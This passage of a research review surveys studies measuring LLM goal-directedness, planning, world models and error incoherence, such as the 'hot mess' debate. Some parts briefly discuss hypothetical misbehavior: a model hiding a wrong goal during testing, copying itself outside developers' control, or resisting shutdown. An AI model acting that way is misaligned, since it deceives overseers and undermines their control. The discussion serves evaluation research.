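| Plan and execute | Choose an arrangement and build it, despite random slips and irrelevant text from Wikipedia | The three above, and building a requested arrangement |
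| Combined | Plan and execute without knowing the heights | All five |

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash from Google. They also tried reasoning models but left them out because those models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The results therefore don't cover the type of model that now leads most benchmarks.

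Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on information gathering and the combined task could be noise. The most common failing was measuring too few times. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when it only had to estimate a single height. The longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain this drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

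More capable models weren't reliably more goal-directed. The two GPT-4 models built requested towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others on the plan-and-execute task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait, though eight models and one blocks world are limited evidence.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in its instructions for information gathering improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its towers stayed well below the attainable height.

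These shortfalls may have causes other than low effort. *STaD* (2026) reports that a model may manage each skill alone but fail when a task requires it to coordinate several. That explanation seems less likely here, since the models' written reasoning nearly always described the right approach. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly and keep their answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring early is trading one goal against another. The method may also overstate goal-directedness, because if a model is careless even when it only has to estimate a height, the formula counts that carelessness as a lack of ability.

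### Models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on the models of 2026. In the closest equivalent, *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how 15 recent models performed as agents with what their benchmark scores would predict. The benchmarks covered seven abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and finding relevant information. The researchers graded how the agents handled bank customers' requests on seven operations, including planning, tracking the situation and recovering from mistakes. They predicted each model's average grade with a regression fitted only to models from other developers.

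| Model | Predicted grade | Actual grade | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.7 | 70.7 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.3 | 68.9 | +6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 72.8 | +6.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66.3 | 65.8 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3 | 65.1 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 54.8 | −13.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted grade of all 15 models but the second-lowest actual grade. The same model solved more competition planning problems than any classical planner it was compared with. It also stopped early in *LifePlanner* (2026), a test of planning with social media data, which resembles measuring each block only once. It used the fewest tokens in that test and found a smaller share of the evidence it needed.

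These gaps are not goal-directedness scores, because they only compare models with each other. Every model could be using only half its ability, and the gaps would not show it. A gap could also come from an ability that the benchmarks missed, such as following a bank's rules through a long conversation. Only the largest gaps mean much, because the predictions were rough. Their average error was 4.5 points, compared with 5.9 for simply guessing the average of the other developers' models.

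The gaps seem stable. Models ranked in a similar order on separate sets of banking tasks. Guo and colleagues also restarted three models from identical points in a conversation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rules repeatedly, more often than the other two, while Claude Fable 5 broke them only occasionally. Adding an instruction to check the requirements before acting didn't change that order.

### When more effort doesn't help

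An agent can also fail by doing too much. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes coding agents that give up before gathering enough evidence from those that continue after the evidence shows they need outside help. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept querying sources whose results they had judged useless. When the researchers raised the budget from 8 actions to 16, agents that knew their budget made about twice as many queries to a failing source and succeeded no more often.

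Raising a model's reasoning effort also has mixed effects. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), higher settings make models check their work more but don't reliably improve the outcome. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting wrongly reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, while a run at a low setting passed. Counting steps or checks is therefore a poor way to measure goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because it scores the result.

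*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a similar formula in a test where overreacting is expensive. A model manages an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Noisy weekly reports contain clues to hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and the model must write down what it believes is happening before it places an order. The model scores 0 if its costs equal those of a simple rule that ignores the clues, and 1 if they equal those of a program that gets the same reports and calculates the probability of each problem. In one run, the rule cost $9,101, the program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so the model scored (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932), or 0.26.

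All four models named between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Yet their average scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one run, DeepSeek recognized a two-week canal closure. It then paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

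Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in acting on their beliefs, not in forming them. But they may overrate the models' beliefs, since part of the shortfall could come from a poor world model. A manager who can name a problem may still misjudge how long it will last, and the program knew the exact probabilities, while the models had only a description in words.

### Comparing an agent's moves with its internal map

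An agent that acts badly on a correct belief can get the same score as one that acts sensibly on a mistaken belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by probing the agent's activations. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid to a goal square. It received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

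The agent chose a best possible step 97% of the time on 7×7 grids and 79% of the time on 15×15 grids. It always did so on grids with no inner walls, but only 67% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

Some grids also contained a key. When the agent needed the key to open a door, it picked up the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

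They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded just before the agent began to reason. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was much less accurate about walls. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe reached 39% accuracy, compared with 76% for the more flexible probe.

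The reconstructed maps may explain some of the agent's mistakes. If the probe placed the goal two squares too far left, a step that was wrong on the real grid might be right on the reconstructed one. Averaged across grid sizes, 58% of the agent's mistaken steps were right on the reconstructed grid. The probes therefore give a reason, which behavior alone can't, to attribute a mistake to a wrong belief about the grid instead of a failure to pursue the goal.

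There are several reasons to doubt that the maps are the agent's beliefs. With only four possible steps, some mistakes will match a wrong map by chance. The explanation also worked least well in mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes and only 37% of them fitted the map. Overall, 82.5% of the agent's steps were right on the reconstructed maps, but about 87% were right on the real grids, so the real grids predicted its steps better. The researchers attribute this partly to forcing a blurry map to show one position for the goal.

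They also tested whether changing the activations changed the agent's steps. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. Swapping activations changed the steps only when the swap covered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Swapping everything the network has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this is little evidence that the agent uses the map the probe found.

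Another probe predicted the agent's next step correctly 42% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66% afterward. Its best accuracy for the next five steps together was only 7%, which it reached before the agent reasoned. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would also beat random guessing, so the 7% result is weak evidence of a detailed latent plan.

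### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define the term differently. For them, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues some utility function helps an observer predict what it does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The observer assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes at some rate, and picks the rate that fits best. The score is the average of

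ln(probability the observer gave to the mouse's choice) − ln(½)

where ½ is the probability from a coin flip. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the first term averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Since ln(½) is −0.69, the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The table applies both definitions to five mice.

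| Mouse | Share of ability used | Predictability from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0.69 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time, but could always find it | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time, and can't smell well enough to do better | 1 | 0.19 |
| Flips a coin, but could always find it | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from it, but could always find it | −1 | 0.69 |

Unlike the predictive score, Everitt and colleagues' formula distinguishes the careless mouse from the one with a poor sense of smell. But the predictive score works without knowing the goal in advance. An observer can try many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the system's behavior, which would be useful if the system might be pursuing something nobody asked for.

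If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, any system that acts predictably gets the top score, much as Shah constructs a utility function to fit any behavior. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider scoring a language model by the text it produces uninformative. They tested their method only on small grids and warn that it may take too much computation in larger settings.

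In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for a sign of goal-directedness inside the network. They reason that a system that does well when rewards are rare must consider distant consequences. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems, using either every token or one random token per text as feedback, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart by their activations. The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned with other problems. But it detects a difference in training, and learning from fewer tokens doesn't necessarily give a language model a goal.

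### What behavior leaves open

Even a complete record of what an agent does in one environment may not reveal what it would do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for agents that have a world model and choose whichever action is best according to that model. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and patients' blood pressure affects how well each works. The AI has correctly learned that treatment A helps 40% of patients and treatment B helps 60%.

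Now suppose that all patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at the healthy level. In one world model that fits all the earlier data, treatment A would now help 20% of patients and treatment B 80%. In another that fits the data equally well, A would help 80% and B 40%. Their predictions can differ because patients with naturally healthy blood pressure may not be like those who need a drug for it in other ways. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

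This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem about recovering an agent's world model, which applies when the researcher can set the agent a wide range of goals in an environment that never changes. Here, the observer watches the agent pursue one goal, and then the environment changes. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, but if the observer knows only that something about the environment has changed, past behavior doesn't rule out any decision.

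All this assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal. Predictions become even less certain if the AI learned a slightly different goal in training, such as its own idea of health instead of the test result that developers rewarded. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who knows nothing about how the two goals are related can't infer anything about the AI's choices in the new environment. A high score for pursuing a given goal in familiar tests is therefore weak evidence about what a model would pursue elsewhere.

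*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior is consistent with all three. Its goal is even harder to identify when there is a second mouse. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have lost the scent or be bluffing, and telling which requires a model of what each mouse believes about the other.

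They also doubt that researchers can read goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the weights couldn't tell which task each network had learned. This is a fair warning that networks can do the same job in many ways, but it is weaker evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which read activations within a single network while it works.

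Their examples show that measurements of goal-directedness depend on how the goal is described. An observer can still rule out some descriptions by changing the situation, for instance by offering the mouse bread instead of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. The block tasks are one such setting, since the instructions state the goal and anyone can check the height of a tower. Identifying a goal that nobody gave the model, such as one it picked up in training, is much harder.

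## Do more capable models fail in a more consistent way?

The pattern of a model's mistakes might be a clue to a goal that nobody gave it. A model pursuing a wrong goal should keep making the same mistake, while a muddled one should make different mistakes on different attempts. Similarly, a cashier who always gives $2 too little change may be stealing, but one who gives $2 too much as often as $2 too little is probably careless.

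In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how this pattern changes as models grow and tasks get harder. They were testing a hypothesis one of them had proposed three years earlier.

### The "hot mess" hypothesis

Many fears about advanced AI depend on the assumption that a very intelligent machine would pursue one fixed goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". He noted that people, apparently the most intelligent animals, change their goals and sabotage their own plans.

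His evidence was a small survey of researchers he knew. Five of them ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence. Among living creatures, organizations and models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

The raters disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. They had to judge both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior and whether the entity undermines itself. A large company with many goals would do badly on the first test even if it pursued them all efficiently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that people may see less coherence in intelligent entities because they understand fewer of those entities' actions.

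He also pointed out that a less coherent agent can be more effective. Suppose an agent's effectiveness is its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If ability rises from 10 to 30 while the share falls from 0.8 to 0.5, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 15.

### Separating repeated mistakes from scattered ones

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with a standard calculation from statistics:

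error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the target, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. The cashier who is always $2 short has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so error-incoherence is 0. The careless cashier also has a squared error of 4, but the mistakes average out to zero, so all of it is from variance and error-incoherence is 1. A third cashier gives the right change half the time and is $4 short the other half, so bias² and variance are both 4 and error-incoherence is 0.5.

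The researchers applied this to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, collecting at least 30 attempts at each question or task. There were four types of test:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of advanced science, and MMLU;
- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software and automatic tests check the result;
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down;
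- a synthetic task, in which small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and in coding tasks that took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, the relationship between length and error-incoherence was nearly identical at every model size, although the larger models got more answers right.

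Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average as the shorter ones, but their errors varied considerably more.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that longer attempts would spread over more wrong answers whichever model was answering. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the four answers to a multiple-choice question, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. The correlation between length and inconsistency would then be real, but it wouldn't show that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

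Giving models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets them think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because models used the extra reasoning to correct mistakes. This reduction was much smaller than the increase that came with unusually long attempts.

Averaging several answers to the same question, known as ensembling, also reduced error-incoherence. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If both started at 0.5, averaging four answers would cut variance to 0.125 and error-incoherence to 0.2. An agent usually can't do this with actions in the real world, because many of them, such as deleting a file, can't be repeated and averaged.

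### What happens as models get larger

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

Error-incoherence rose more clearly with size on the synthetic task. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. But these networks had at most 5 million weights. They also always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from starting at different points on the bowl, not from repeated attempts at one problem.

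RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the experiments. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that it rose clearly in two of three settings. But those two were the synthetic task and the 2023 survey, so the evidence from actual language models is mixed. In its revised summary, the team calls the relationship between size and incoherence "inconsistent".

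### A better model can get a worse score

Two imaginary models show why a high score can be hard to interpret. Each answers ten two-option questions many times. Model S always gets the same five questions right and the other five wrong. Model L always gets nine right and gets the tenth right half the time.

To apply the formula, we write each answer as two numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the other. If the correct answer is (1, 0), the wrong answer is (0, 1), and the squared distance between them is 2. All of S's error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. On L's tenth question, the average answer is (0.5, 0.5), which gives a bias² of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. L's error-incoherence is therefore 0.5, even though L is wrong on only 5% of attempts and S on 50%.

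In fact, if a model gets a two-option question right with probability p, its error-incoherence on that question is simply p:

variance / error = 2p(1 − p) / 2(1 − p) = p

The same is true of each automatic test in SWE-bench, where p is the share of attempts that pass. As a model masters a hard question, it may go from always wrong to sometimes right to always right. Its error-incoherence on that question rises toward 1, and then the question drops out of the total because there are no errors left. On easy questions, a larger model may make few occasional errors, so most of its remaining errors are ones it repeats across attempts. This could produce the pattern Hägele and colleagues found, in which error-incoherence falls on easy questions and rises on hard ones, without any change in the models' goals.

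The effect is more extreme in the version of the measure that the researchers mainly used for multiple-choice questions. This version uses logarithms, and its average puts nearly all the weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias almost disappears and nearly all the error counts as variance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question. The last column shows the results of the squared version for the same sets.

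| Correct answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Error-incoherence, logarithmic | Error-incoherence, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

In both versions, a model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that answers at random. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with both. The logarithmic version is less extreme in their main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, because the models gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter.

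Graham and colleagues then reanalyzed the original data on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, so by these measures larger models are more consistent.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a small model always gets six of ten hard questions wrong and gets the other four right half the time. On the same questions, a larger model always gets one wrong, gets three right half the time and always gets six right. If each question has two options, the chance that two attempts disagree falls from 20% to 15%, but error-incoherence rises from 0.13 to 0.30. The larger model changes its answer less often, but repeated mistakes make up a smaller share of its errors.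 Hägele and colleagues were asking about the makeup of the errors, which their measure captures, but it doesn't show that larger models behave more erratically overall.

### Do random slips say anything about preferences?

A model with stable goals may still give random answers to hard questions. A model with the goal of helping people and one with the goal of seizing power would both have reason to answer a chemistry question correctly. If their answers vary, that suggests the question is hard for them, but it tells us very little about their goals. Repeated mistakes are ambiguous too, since Model S might have five false beliefs.

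RobertM makes a related objection to the synthetic task, arguing that the smallest networks consistently missed the target because they couldn't reach it, not because they were optimizing for a different one.

A commenter on RobertM's post gave perhaps the best defense of the measure. If an AI became very good at achieving goals before it learned the right one, it would usually know the best action for its wrong goal and take it, so its failures would look alike. Scattered failures would therefore be some evidence that this hadn't happened. This argument seems right when the wrong goal and the right one would lead to different actions, but they rarely would on exam questions and bug fixes.

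The argument also fails if the model hides its goal during testing. One of the researchers replied to RobertM that a deceptive model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That would be true once the model acted on its goal, but a test would miss the bias if the model behaved well throughout it.

A high share of variance in a model's errors doesn't rule out a few serious, consistent failures. If an assistant made 999 random slips and stole money the one time it had the chance, nearly all its errors would look like carelessness. Acting randomly is also the best way to achieve some goals. In rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent, the best strategy is to choose each move at random, with equal probability, so a perfect player's moves would vary from game to game.

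The safety questions are more relevant to preferences. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable, but it suggests the model had no firm preference on that question. Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent model could also give varying answers if the question were ambiguous or if the model didn't care which option it chose. They cite a 2025 study of GPT-4o's choices between saving people of different nationalities. When the researchers added a neutral option, the model chose it every time.

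More capable models have fewer preference cycles, but their errors can still be scattered. As a model improves, it can rank outcomes more consistently even while chance causes a growing share of its remaining mistakes on hard problems.

In response to the criticism, one of the researchers wrote that calling the measure "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. He or she also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligent AI. Another defended the paper's main argument, saying that trends measured in small models often continue in much larger ones and are a better guide than thought experiments. The team then revised its summary to use "error incoherence". The researchers also stress that if developers train a model toward a badly chosen objective, its errors may well be consistent.

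*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) suggests a way to separate three causes of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read long before, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and choose badly anyway. Researchers could test for the first cause by repeating the instruction just before the decision, and for the second by prompting the agent to gather more information. Only the failures that remained would point to bad values. The post predicts that lost instructions account for most of the inconsistency, but it has no data to test this.

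### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated Hägele and colleagues' measurements on models from 2026, but Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic for a different type of inconsistency. These included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 questions that they considered clear and important enough that conflicting answers should not be due to ambiguity or indifference. One question was what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

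The models rarely contradicted themselves. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. This is better evidence of stable positions than exam results are, but developers train models to give certain answers to many of these questions, and the answers were statements, not actions. The models also ran with little or no reasoning, so the study can't show whether their answers would vary more when they reason for longer.

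Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples were much less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code who it was, it gave five incompatible identities across 20 answers. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but this one doesn't look like an agent with a stable wrong goal. The inconsistency may come from the narrow training, though. In two other models, fine-tuned on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data made them as consistent as the original model.

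## Do the ingredients rise together with scale and training?

More capable models tend to plan better and rank outcomes more decisively, and they also improve on some measures of world modeling. The ingredients could therefore come bundled, at least in the sense of being correlated, but none of these studies measured all three in the same models. The evidence consists of separate trends, mostly from different models, that each relate one ingredient to size or general capability.

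### Two ingredients in the same models

Guo and colleagues come closest to measuring two ingredients at once. In their banking tests, they graded 15 recent models on state tracking (using new information and tool results correctly) and planning (acting in an order that respected the task's rules and dependencies). The published scores for the two correlate at 0.83. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 80.7 for state tracking and 84.3 for planning, while MiniMax M3 scored 63.7 and 65.2.

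General ability doesn't seem to fully explain the correlation between state-tracking and planning scores. Adjusting for each model's average on the study's seven benchmark scores lowers the correlation only to about 0.68. The grading may explain the rest, since both scores come from the same conversations and the same automated graders. An agent that misread a customer's account could lose marks for state tracking and again for the plan it built on that mistake.

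Guo and colleagues didn't measure preferences. Mazeika and colleagues ran the closest equivalent test for preferences, in which models valued uncertain events such as elections, but its single score depends on both the world model and the preferences.

### One factor behind ten benchmarks

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables that may explain why many scores rise and fall together. Psychologists developed it for intelligence tests, after noticing that people who did well on one type of question tended to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to the scores of 156 language models on ten standard benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance. Each benchmark's correlation with that factor, called its loading, was above 0.76, so the factor explained at least about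 58% (0.76²) of the variance in each.

A common cause can produce this pattern among unrelated things, so it is weaker evidence for one general ability than it seems. For example, children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. A factor analysis of children between 5 and 15 would find a strong common factor, even though growing taller doesn't increase a child's vocabulary.

Differences in size may make language models' scores rise and fall together, as differences in age can in people. Ryan Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers borrowed factor analysis from psychology without accounting for the scaling laws that link a model's size to its performance, which have no equivalent in human populations. He analyzed a large set of results from a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for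 size. He then fitted a different statistical model, in which size influences several capabilities and these in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. The estimated capabilities also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws did.

The ten benchmarks all measure performance, so their common factor can't show whether preferences belong to the bundle. The factor also doesn't cover every ability. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, a set of visual pattern-completion puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, both figures are rough.

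### Planning as a habit

Benchmarks measure how well a model does a task, but not how it goes about it. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (September 2026) applied factor analysis to behavior instead in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They took 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 50 types of scaffolding, and had a language model label what the agent was doing at each step. They also counted types of words. From the resulting 318 features, they kept the 79 that were stable within a task, held up across tasks and distinguished one model from another.

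These features reduced to six factors. Four describe writing style, such as how talkative the agent is, and the other two describe how planful and how deliberate its behavior is. A planful agent says what it will do next at almost every step and returns to planning after it evaluates a result. A deliberate agent spends much of each step analyzing what it has just observed.

| | Correlation with release date | Correlation with task success |
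|---|---|---|
| Planfulness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Deliberation | −0.24 | 0.06 |

Newer models are therefore more planful but slightly less deliberate. If the ingredients rose together, we might expect agents to pay more attention to the state of the world as they planned more. However, these scores measure visible habits, not ability. A model that sums up an observation in one sentence may understand it better than one that needs five, and the scores leave out latent planning. Nearly all of OpenAI's models scored below average for planfulness, possibly because OpenAI hides much of their reasoning.

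The two factors also don't show that planning and deliberation are independent, because the method makes the factors uncorrelated by design. The study provides better evidence about self-knowledge. Planfulness correlated at only 0.12 with the models' self-rated conscientiousness on a personality questionnaire, which is indistinguishable from zero. In people, such answers typically correlate with matching behavior at about 0.30.

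### Holding capability fixed

Suppose someone did measure both planning and preference coherence in many models and found that they correlated at 0.6. To find out whether the link went beyond general capability, they could calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how two things correlate among models that are equal on a third. If x is planning, y is coherence and z is capability, the formula is

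r(xy, holding z fixed) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

If planning and coherence correlate at 0.6 with each other, and at 0.8 and 0.75 respectively with capability, the numerator of their partial correlation is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. A model that planned unusually well for its capability would then be no more likely than any other to have unusually coherent preferences. If planning and coherence correlated at 0.8, the partial correlation would be about 0.50, and capability would not fully explain the correlation between them.

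When Mazeika and colleagues tested how consistently models valued uncertain events, the models' errors correlated at −0.68 with their general knowledge scores. A hypothetical planning test could easily correlate at 0.9 with those same scores. It would then correlate at about −0.6 with the errors, even if planning and preferences had nothing else in common. Without an adjustment for general knowledge, that correlation could be mistaken for strong evidence of a direct link between planning and coherent preferences.

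The adjustment can also mislead by removing too little or too much. It removes too little if the capability measure is noisy. In the invented example, a measure that captured only 80% of the variation in true capability would leave a partial correlation of about 0.23, although there is no real link. The adjustment removes too much if the capability measure includes planning problems, because it then takes out some of the planning the researchers wanted to study.

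Having few models also makes the estimate imprecise. With 20 independent models, an estimated partial correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.45. With eight, the interval would run from about −0.75 to 0.75, which would exclude only very strong correlations.

Models from one family share much of their design, training data and post-training, so they aren't independent data points. Suppose ten models in one family plan well and have coherent preferences, while ten in another plan badly and have incoherent preferences. A chart of all 20 models would show a strong correlation, but it would compare only two ways of training a model, which might differ in many other respects. In the scores of Guo and colleagues, the link between state tracking and planning is just as strong when each of the eight families counts only once, so it doesn't depend on counting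 related models separately.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of more capable models are more similar to one another, and they suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. If models from different developers learned similar rankings from similar text, counting them as separate confirmations would overstate the evidence.

### What post-training changes

A better test for bundling is to change something about a model and see which ingredients change with it. Post-training is a good place to start because a base model and its post-trained version share the same pretraining.

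Preferences seem much more coherent after post-training. In Ajayi and colleagues' ladder test, where a model should choose an improved outcome at least as often as a worse one, GLM-4.5 Base passed only 10.1% of the time, while the average across the models compared was 59.5%. But a base model only continues text, and it may not treat the prompt as a question to answer with "A" or "B". *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports this problem in a comparison of models as judges of written work. The base models it tested couldn't do the task at all, so the gap between the base and post-trained versions reflected both learning to do the task and whatever else post-training had added. GLM-4.5 Base's low score may also partly reflect an inability to do the task.

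For world modeling, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. It considered only statements that both versions believed, about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. The instruction-tuned version held these beliefs more stably in 77.8% of comparisons, although the size and direction of the effect varied. A planner needs beliefs that don't change from one step to the next, but a stable belief can still be false.

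Instruction tuning shifts different models' values in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models weigh a person's own preferences against the norms of their culture. Instruction tuning moved Llama strongly and Qwen mildly toward allowing personal preferences, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward following cultural norms. Different developers' post-training therefore seems to teach different priorities, but this comparison does not show whether those priorities became more coherent.

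The comparison of Qwen-3 models before and after post-training was inconclusive about latent planning. Post-training may thus stabilize beliefs and preferences more than it improves latent planning. But the evidence for this comes from different studies of different models, and nobody has tracked all three ingredients through the training of a single model.

### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answers is a cleaner intervention, because in some models reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several model families on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Across families and sizes, models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned.

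Arithmetic may explain this result. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before choosing between a certain payment and a gamble, it nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. An agent that always chooses this way automatically satisfies all four axioms, because the amount of money serves as its utility function. Reasoning may therefore help a model calculate without making its values more settled.

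Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ladders of Ajayi and colleagues varied the quality of outcomes as well as sums of money, and reasoning still raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Comparing options carefully may be enough to make choices more consistent, whatever the options are.

Reasoning also brought large gains on classical planning problems, so it is the best example of a single change that improves two ingredients. But writing out intermediate steps helps with many difficult questions, and this alone could explain both improvements, so they don't show that planning and preferences share mechanisms.

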